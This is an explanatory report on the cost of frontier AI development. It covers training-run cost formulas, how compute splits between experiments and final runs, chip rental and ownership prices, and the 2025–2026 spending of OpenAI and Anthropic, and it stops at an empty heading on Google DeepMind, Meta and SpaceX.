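# What it costs to reach the frontier of AI, compared with annual research budgets and startup funding

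## What counts as the cost of a frontier AI system?

A frontier AI system is one that performs as well as the best AI systems at a stated date. In 2026 these are large general-purpose models, which write text and software, answer technical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a handful of companies build them, and those companies' main expense is compute, which means both the computation a model requires and the specialised chips that perform it.

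The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Other figures in circulation are a hundred times smaller or larger, and many of them are also correct because they cover different things, such as a single training run, a year of research, or a data centre that will stand for decades.

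Compute is measured in several units. The smallest is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Training a large model takes 10²⁴ FLOP or more. Engineers also count chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), which they can multiply by an hourly rental price to get a cost in dollars. The usual unit for a whole fleet of chips is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A newer, faster chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent.

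### How developers make a model, and what they pay for

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. Before any training, staff and contractors collect and clean the data, which takes a great deal of labour. Researchers then train small models to compare data mixtures and settings, and try the most promising ones at larger scale. In the next step, pre-training, the computer works through an enormous body of text, code and images and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts that material well. Chips account for most of the cost of this step, which, according to Bengio and colleagues, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months.

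Pre-training produces a base model that holds a lot of information but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the cost of this stage used to be labour. Reasoning models have added a large compute cost, because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer and reinforcement learning needs a huge number of these long attempts.

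*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured this for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Excluding a stage that both versions shared, post-training the larger reasoning model took 17 times as much energy as post-training its ordinary counterpart. Generating the attempts used 87% of that energy. The chips that updated the parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for attempts.

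To release a model, engineers connect it to an interface, filters and other software, and test the result. Most of this cost is again labour. Running the finished model, which is called inference, then costs money with every use, and the total rises with the number of customers and the length of the answers. A research group that has no outside users avoids most of this cost, but it still pays for inference when it generates practice attempts or synthetic data (training material that a model produces).

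The final training run is the pre-training and post-training of the model that the developer releases, excluding the experiments before it. It accounts for a small share of the computing. Olmo 3 took 8.34 million chip-hours, of which final runs used 1.49 million. The other 82% went to searches for good settings, failed runs and comparisons. Experiments made up 68.5% of the chip-hours in pre-training and more than 91% in every post-training stage. These totals exclude another 4.9 million hours, on a different type of chip, for synthetic data.

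The split is probably not peculiar to small research groups, although Olmo 3's largest model has only 32 billion parameters. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that final runs took 10–23% of research compute spending at three companies of very different size. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports shares between 0.9% and 15.5% for Moshi, a speech model, depending on the component and the training phase. The most standard component had a much higher share than the rest, as expected if novelty makes experiments necessary.

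Research compute includes experiments, synthetic data, models that are never released, and final runs. The company percentages are shares of spending. Experiments usually run at lower utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, so the final run's share of the computation is likely to be higher than its share of the spending.

### A level that moves every few months

An estimate of the cost of reaching the frontier needs a date, because the best systems keep improving. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the scores it published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and its GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A developer who set out in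 August 2025 to match GPT-5 and did so thirteen months later would have been about 16 points behind the leader.

Some sources define the frontier by compute instead. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. That suits a study of costs, but it can pick out different models than a definition based on capability. By Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about an eighth of that, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher. Below, "frontier" refers to a level of capability.

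### Being first, catching up and staying in front

A developer who wants to be the first to reach a new level of capability has to pay for exploration, including approaches that fail, because nobody has yet shown which methods work at that level and no stronger model exists to learn from. The relevant cost is at least a year of research compute, and usually several years.

Matching the same level later is cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a two-step function. If *i* is the money a developer invests in training compute, hardware turns it into *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

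*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The investment needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The cost of matching a given AI capability falls as chips improve and as algorithmic progress reduces the compute required. Chip improvement is fairly steady, with performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ enormously. The standard older estimate is that the compute needed for pre-training fell threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes post-training and estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold annual reduction for 2023 to 2025.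 Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Any estimate of the cost of catching up therefore depends on the rate assumed. If a capability requires $100 million of training compute today, matching it in a year at fixed chip prices would cost $33 million at the threefold rate and $5 million at the 20-fold rate.

Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates a several-fold saving across a broad range of tasks, and a much larger one on narrow tasks. Distillation only works if somebody else has built the stronger model and lets others use it.

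Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give a rough measure of how long it takes to match the frontier, since most of their developers have far less compute than the leaders. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with roughly ten times the estimated training compute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026.

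Whether a follower has matched a frontier system depends on the test, however. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in computer security skills. Followers also have to pay for research. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two smaller companies that Denain and Wu examined, both trail the leaders, yet they still spent over three-quarters of their research compute money on work other than final training runs.

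Staying at the frontier year after year is the most expensive goal, because the developer must pay to be near the frontier repeatedly, at a rising price. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year. On that trend, a fixed sum that covers one frontier run this year covers 29% of one next year and 8% the year after. Better methods do not let a fixed budget keep up, since the leaders get them too and apply them to more compute. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors keep their advantage even as older capabilities spread, unless performance reaches a ceiling. Epoch AI likewise doubts that cleverness, copying and distillation together make up for a tenfold gap in compute, though it calls its evidence limited.

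### Five sums that pass for "the cost"

| Sum | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Compute for the pre-training and post-training of one released model | What would it cost to repeat the run with the recipe in hand? |
| A year of research compute | Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and final runs over twelve months | What does it cost to find the recipe? |
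| Whole annual spending | Research compute plus inference for customers, salaries, data, offices and sales | How much money does the organisation need each year? |
| Purchase price of the hardware | Chips, servers and networking at the price of buying them outright | How much capital must a buyer have before starting? |
| Compute commitments | Contracts to pay for future capacity, often over many years and often not cancellable | What does the developer owe even if its plans fail? |

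The gap between a run and the hardware under it can be very wide. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the chips, servers and networking used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the run itself, with its electricity, cost $40 million. The $40 million is an amortised cost: it charges the run only for the part of the hardware's useful life that the run took up, since the chips could do other work afterwards. It is a fair answer to what GPT-4's final run consumed. It is no help to someone who has $40 million and hopes to buy the same machines. Renting avoids the up-front payment, at a price: public cloud rates gave figures about twice as high as amortised cost on average. (How to work out the price of a run is the subject of the next section.)

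Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion as of May 2026, and the yearly operating cost at $0.9 billion. AI developers often don't own the data centres they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. One company's compute commitment may therefore pay for another company's capital expenditure, and adding the two would then count the same chips twice.

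In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5 probably used more in total once experiments are included. Compute figures also leave out staff costs. Research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of development cost in four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely, all from 2023 or earlier.

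### Where the money comes from, and how long it lasts

An annual budget is what an organisation can spend in one year from any source, such as a research grant, a university department's allocation or a state programme. It normally renews, subject to approval.

A startup raises most of its early money by selling shares to investors in rounds. The first main round, called the seed round, often comes when the company has little more than a team and an idea. By the second, the Series A, investors expect some results. The money from each of these rounds usually has to last one to three years. Later rounds (Series B, C and so on) work the same way but raise larger sums. Investors who buy shares own part of the company but are not promised repayment. Lenders expect to be repaid with interest, so debt mostly suits companies with steady income or assets a lender could seize, such as chips. Revenue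 from customers doesn't have to be repaid, but earning it uses compute for inference.

A round is a stock of money, like water in a tank, and an annual budget is a flow. Comparing them directly makes the startup look richer than it is. The conversion divides the round by the number of months it must last and multiplies by twelve:

annual budget = (size of round ÷ months it must last) × 12

Suppose a startup raises a $12 million seed round and plans to raise again after 24 months. It can spend $500,000 a month, or $6 million a year, the same as a university laboratory with a $6 million annual budget. Over five years, the laboratory receives $30 million, while the startup has its $12 million plus whatever it can raise or earn later. The startup could spend all its money in the first year, but it would then need to raise again 12 months sooner.

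If salaries and rent take half of the $6 million, $3 million a year remains for compute. With Olmo 3's split between experiments and final runs, about $540,000 of that would go to final runs. If the startup signs a three-year contract for that compute, it commits to paying $9 million in all, but the seed round runs out after two years. The company would have to raise more money to pay the $3 million due in the third year.

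## How is the price of one training run worked out?

The compute cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it takes multiplied by the price of a chip-hour. Developers seldom publish their chip-hours, so outsiders usually estimate the number of operations and work out how long the chips need for them. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

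The expression in brackets is the number of operations that one chip completes in an hour. An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. At 35% utilisation, it completes about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would take about 400 million chip-hours, or 167 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $0.8 billion.

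The result is very sensitive to utilisation and price. For the same run:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 281 million | $0.42 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.84 billion | $1.12 billion |
| 35% | 401 million | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.20 billion | $1.60 billion |
| 20% | 702 million | $1.05 billion | $1.40 billion | $2.11 billion | $2.81 billion |

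The highest figure is almost seven times the lowest, even though every cell is based on the same number of operations. That number is usually an estimate too, often a rough one.

### Counting the operations

If a developer publishes the size of its model and of its training data, anyone can count the operations. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the standard approximation:

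FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, has 405 billion parameters, so each token takes about 2.4 trillion operations. Epoch AI estimates that the whole run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the active ones.

In *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, Epoch AI prefers this method to the main alternative, which starts from the hardware and usually requires a guess about utilisation. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s. The V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at an assumed 30% utilisation the run took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone who knows the chip-hours can estimate the cost without this calculation by multiplying them by the price per chip-hour.

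When a developer publishes neither kind of information, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the model probably took. In a check on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry in the database. At 90% confidence, the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one, and 31 of a "speculative" one. Cost is proportional to FLOP, so a speculative estimate of $100 million has a 90% confidence range of about $3 million to $3 billion. Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it had only second-hand reports about the hardware and the training time.

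### Speed, utilisation and price

Peak speed is the most certain input because the manufacturer publishes it, but it depends on the number format. For a model that MiniMax trained in 8-bit arithmetic, Denain and Wu use a peak about 50% higher than for 16-bit training, which cuts the estimated cost by a third.

Utilisation falls below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%. Some developers report their own figures. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the open model BLOOM, reached 48% on Nvidia's A100 chips. Denain and Wu assume only 15–35% for the pre-training of Chinese models on the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips.

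The price of a chip-hour depends on the date and the contract. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which uses a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The run in the example above would have cost $0.68 billion at the October price and $0.94 billion at the March price.

Posted prices are much higher. On 10 October 2026, IntuitionLabs found H100s listed at $3.99 an hour at Lambda and Runpod, two specialised cloud companies, and at $5.97 an hour for prepaid blocks of time at Amazon's cloud business. Posted prices are a poor guide to the cost of a frontier run, because most rental is under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. AI developers who want very large clusters mostly sign for four or five years, and the prices in those deals are rarely public.

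Newer chips cost more per hour but also perform more computation in that time. Sarı found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median posted price of the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. If the formula uses the $5.45 price, it also needs the newer chip's peak speed, or it will greatly overstate the run's cost.

### Owning, renting and buying

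Cottier and colleagues studied training costs in 2024, when few estimates were public. They selected 41 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023 based on training compute, and collected 142 purchase and rental prices for chips. They estimated costs in three ways: amortised hardware plus energy, cloud rental prices, and the full cost of development, including staff.

For the amortised cost, they first worked out what it cost to buy each chip, with its share of the server and the network. An A100 that sold for $15,000 in 2020 comes to about $31,000 on this basis. They then assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, so that after a year it is worth 72% of its purchase price. As an approximation, each hour of training uses up this fraction of the hardware's value at the start of the run:

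0.32 ÷ 8,760

Here 0.32 is the yearly loss of value and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The A100 would therefore cost about $1.13 an hour when new and $0.81 an hour after a year, plus electricity. On average, the chips made up 44% of the total cost of a run, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%.

By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million, the two most expensive runs announced by then. The cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Gemini Ultra cost less than GPT-4 even though Epoch AI estimates that it took more than twice as many operations. One reason is that Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs, which cost Google less than Nvidia's chips cost other companies. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their cost at about $5,000 each.

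The rental method, which is simpler, multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company charged at the time. Cottier and colleagues used the rate for a three-year commitment because they had requested quotes and found that customers could often negotiate well below the posted price. Costs estimated this way grew 2.5-fold a year, almost the same rate as with the amortised method, but were about twice as high on average. BLOOM's final run, for example, took 1.16 million A100-hours, which comes to about $0.8 million by the amortised method (roughly $0.70 an hour) and $2.0 million by the rental method (roughly $1.70 an hour).

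The rental figure is higher partly because it covers real costs that the amortised method leaves out, such as the building, staff, maintenance and loan interest. A cloud company has to recover these from its customers, along with a profit and the cost of hours when nobody rents the chips. The rental figure also overstates what large developers spend, because they own their hardware or pay less than the public rate, so Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for frontier models. That method suits Google well, but the rental figure is closer to what a startup that has to rent would pay.

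The rental and ownership estimates don't always differ by a factor of two. For Grok 4, Epoch AI used both a rental price of about $2 an hour and a depreciation method that included electricity, and both gave $490 million. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies competed hard on price until late 2025, which may have brought rents close to the cost of ownership. But by early 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before. Under Cottier and colleagues' formula, a chip loses about half its value in two years. If old chips hold their value, a run costs an owner less than the formula gives, while a renter pays more.

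Buying the cluster costs far more than a single training run. By the formula above, a 90-day run that starts a year after the purchase uses up about 6% of the purchase price. The figure for GPT-4's run, on $800 million of hardware, was close to that, at 5%. The ratio was similar for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, the cluster where xAI trained the model, contained over $7 billion of hardware as of June 2025, or about 14 times the cost of the run.

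### Adding experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues' third method covers the whole development of a model. They applied it to GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. To allow for experiments and failed attempts, they multiplied the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4. To estimate staff costs, they counted the contributors listed on each paper, guessed how much of their time the project took, and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year, including equity.

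The staff share is 29–49% with equity and 19–33% without it. Gemini Ultra had the highest share. Google listed 941 contributors to it, compared with 284 for GPT-4, and Cottier and colleagues suspect that their method overstates how much many of them worked on it. The multiplier used to allow for experiments now looks low. It should be between four and ten if final runs take only 10–23% of research compute spending, as Denain and Wu found. However, their figures cover a company's whole research programme, including work on models it never released.

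The third method helps explain why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a higher cost for training GPT-4 than the $40 million estimate. He put it at more than $100 million, as Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's entire development at $90 million, and salaries would take the total past $100 million. Altman's figure is compatible with the $40 million estimate if he was counting more than the final run.

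They may also differ because the estimate is imprecise. For models trained on Nvidia-type chips, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues could check their method against only two models with public figures for both cost and computing. BLOOM's final run probably cost about $1.2 million, between their amortised and rental estimates. Meta's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million for OPT-175B, which makes the rental estimate 25% too low and the amortised estimate 65% too low.

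### The most expensive runs since GPT-4

| Model and release date | Cost | What it counts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $40 million | Amortised hardware and electricity, final run | Cottier and colleagues, from second-hand reports on the hardware |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | $30 million | Amortised hardware and electricity, final run | Cottier and colleagues, with an estimated chip price |
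| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | "A few" tens of millions of dollars | Training, not further defined | Anthropic's chief executive |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | "A few tens of millions of dollars" | Training, not further defined | Comments from Anthropic |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Rental of chips, final run | Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of the inputs |
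| Grok 4, July 2025 | $490 million | Rental of chips; same result with depreciation and electricity | Epoch AI, from vague statements by xAI |

The range for GPT-4.5 is wide because it comes from multiplying three uncertain inputs. Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that training took 90 to 165 days, and that each H100 cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. The ends of the range are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be at their lowest or highest together. The middle of each gives somewhat under $0.5 billion. An estimate based on the number of operations is much lower. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed an imprecise estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which would cost only about $100 million at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour per H100. Epoch AI based its cost estimate on the hardware because it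 had better evidence about the cluster than about the operations.

The Grok 4 figures aren't fully consistent either. Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours is well below the 400 million in the worked example, so its cost estimate is $490 million rather than $800 million. To complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many H100-hours, the chips would have needed 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which is above the usual range. Either xAI did part of the training in a faster number format, or the estimate of H100-hours or FLOP is off.

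Epoch AI's undated summary of its main findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date, in 2023 dollars, using Epoch AI's database. The chart's latest observation, from July 2026, shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Ten times GPT-4's $40 million is close to the estimate for Grok 4, so the most expensive run on public record is probably still that model, from mid-2025. The chart rises only when somebody can estimate the cost of a more expensive run, so it would not show a $1 billion run in 2026 if the company published nothing about it.

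A tenfold rise between March 2023 and July 2026 is roughly a doubling every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives faster growth, at 3.5-fold a year. That is close to what its other trends imply, since training compute grows fivefold a year, chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, and 5 ÷ 1.49 is 3.4. Missing data may explain some of the difference, but developers also stopped making each final run much larger than the last. Each earlier GPT model took about 100 times the compute of its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, which would have cost $1.6 billion using the inputs of the worked example. OpenAI built GPT-5 with a small fraction of that compute.

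Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment company Cisco, has said that training a frontier model now costs $3–5 billion, according to an undated item from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. That is six to ten times the Grok 4 estimate. Cisco doesn't train frontier models, and the item gives no method. The figure seems more plausible as the cost of developing a model, including all its experiments, than as the cost of a single run.

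Leading developers disclose very little of the information needed to price a training run. In March 2026 Altman said that OpenAI was training what he thought would be the best model in the world at its first site in Abilene, Texas, according to *GPT 6*, an online log of news about the model. He did not give a price. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It labels nine of the estimates high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the 33 models have no FLOP figure.

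Some of the FLOP figures were themselves derived from costs. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used Anthropic's cost figure of a "few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Calculating the cost from that range would only reproduce Anthropic's figure.

### How reinforcement learning changes the sum

The formula can use a single utilisation figure for pre-training, but it needs a separate term for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference and so achieves lower utilisation.

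chip-hours = (pre-training FLOP ÷ pre-training utilisation + reinforcement learning FLOP ÷ its utilisation) ÷ (peak FLOP per second × 3,600)

During pre-training the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. When a model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every new token and does little arithmetic each time. Engineers run many attempts in parallel to do more arithmetic per fetch, but some attempts are much longer than others, and chips may sit idle until the last ones finish.

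Denain and Wu give the utilisation of reinforcement learning as 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The choice makes a big difference. Suppose that a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the worked example goes to reinforcement learning, while the rest still runs at 35% and chips still cost $2 an hour:

| Utilisation in reinforcement learning | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
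| 20% | 461 million | $0.9 billion |
| 10% | 602 million | $1.2 billion |
| 5% | 883 million | $1.8 billion |
| 1% | 3.1 billion | $6.3 billion |

At 5%, this fifth of the operations accounts for almost two-thirds of the cost.

Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six, so writing would cost a third as much at equal utilisation. If utilisation during writing falls below a third of the pre-training rate, or about 12% in this example, writing a token costs more than training on one. The developer also pays to train on the attempts it keeps.

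The hourly price may also differ between the training and inference parts of a run. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s can still offer the best value for training, while inference with many large models runs best on Nvidia's newest systems, which link dozens of chips together. A developer that uses both kinds of hardware has to price the two parts separately.

Outsiders also know little about how much reinforcement learning a model received. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI assumed that this extra training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. It couldn't narrow the range with test scores, because reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which may change how their scores relate to training compute. Its mid-2025 list therefore gives no FLOP figure for o1 or o3.

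## What does a frontier developer spend in a year, and on what?

OpenAI's costs came to $34 billion in 2025, about 70 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. Zitron published the main figures from the company's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* verified the documents.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
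|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5-fold |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8-fold |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2-fold |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7-fold |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 33.98 | 2.7-fold |
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5-fold |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4-fold |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its product, which for OpenAI is mostly inference. Research and development covers research compute, data and pay for researchers and engineers. It was the largest expense in both years, but its share of total costs fell from 63% to 56%, mainly because OpenAI spent five times as much on sales and marketing as it had the year before.

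These lines sort costs by purpose, so compute appears in several. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which rents it data centre capacity, give a better idea of the compute bill. They came to $17.2 billion in 2025, just over half of total costs. OpenAI booked $10.59 billion of this as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. Zitron believes the $10.59 billion is most likely the cost of training models. It probably includes experiments as well as final runs, since both need rented chips. The remaining $8.6 billion of research and development spending has to cover researchers' pay, data, and any research compute from other suppliers.

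Epoch AI's figures imply a similar total of about $17 billion for 2025. It reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. It also estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, whereas about 64% of the payments to Microsoft were for research and 36% for serving customers. The audited payments are probably the better evidence, although they cover only one supplier. On either split, OpenAI spent far more on research compute than the $5 billion that Denain and Wu report for 2024.

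### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic reports this as a single expense covering both research and customers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, is dated 26 October 2026, and the company added its third-quarter results a week later.

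The quarterly figures below combine that total with data from three other sources. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives second-quarter compute. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, from the Chinese news site TMTPost, gives third-quarter compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue and operating results. The first quarter is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

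| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All other operating costs | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Total operating costs | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic spent $34.5 billion over these nine months, including $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure. The total is slightly more than OpenAI spent in all of 2025. The nine-month accounts are unaudited.

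Anthropic spent 23 times as much on compute in the third quarter as in all of 2023, when it spent $433 million, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026. The third-quarter spending amounts to an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about 90 times the 2023 total. OpenAI's compute spending has grown more slowly, at about threefold a year.

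Some of the latest increase in Anthropic's spending reflects higher prices. Half of its third-quarter compute bill, $5.0 billion, was for capacity under short-term commitments, which according to the filing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. The amount of computing therefore probably grew less than spending, which rose 78% from the second quarter to the third. A new entrant that needed chips at short notice would also get fewer of them for its money.

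The other item was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations, over a quarter of the $7.6 billion that Anthropic spent on things other than compute. Share-based pay was probably about another $1.1 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the quarter. On revenue of $17 billion, that is a profit of $2.5 billion, or $3.1 billion more than the actual result. The adjustment excludes the donation charge and share-based pay, so the rest of the difference after the $2.0 billion charge should be mostly share-based pay. After both items, about $4.5 billion is left for salaries, data, sales, offices and everything else.

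Anthropic spent most of its first-half compute bill on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Of the $8.9 billion total, at least $4.5 billion went to research and development and less than $3 billion to serving customers.

The share that went to serving customers seems to have been higher in 2025. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's costs that year at $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative. They predate the prospectus and rely on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, about projections Anthropic made near the end of the year.

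They do fit what the prospectus later disclosed. Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $1.38 billion in the third quarter, so it needed almost $2 billion in the fourth to reach the projected $4.5 billion. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue per dollar spent on compute in the fourth quarter, which implies a compute bill of $2.8–2.9 billion. That would leave about $3.9 billion of Epoch AI's compute total for the first nine months, which is plausible given that the company's spending was growing fourfold a year.

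If the 2025 estimates are roughly right, inference took 60% of Anthropic's revenue that year, but less than a fifth in the first half of 2026. In those six months, customers paid at least $13 billion more than the compute used to serve them cost, which more than covered the company's research compute. A laboratory or startup without customers would have to find all the money for that research compute elsewhere.

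Net losses are a poor guide to what either company spends. OpenAI's net loss was $38.5 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Both companies had raised money through instruments that investors can convert into shares. As the companies became more valuable, accounting rules required them to record the rising value of these instruments as a loss, although no money left the companies. The operating costs in the tables above exclude these losses.

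They also exclude nearly all capital expenditure, but this makes little difference for a company that rents its chips. Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026, about 5% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

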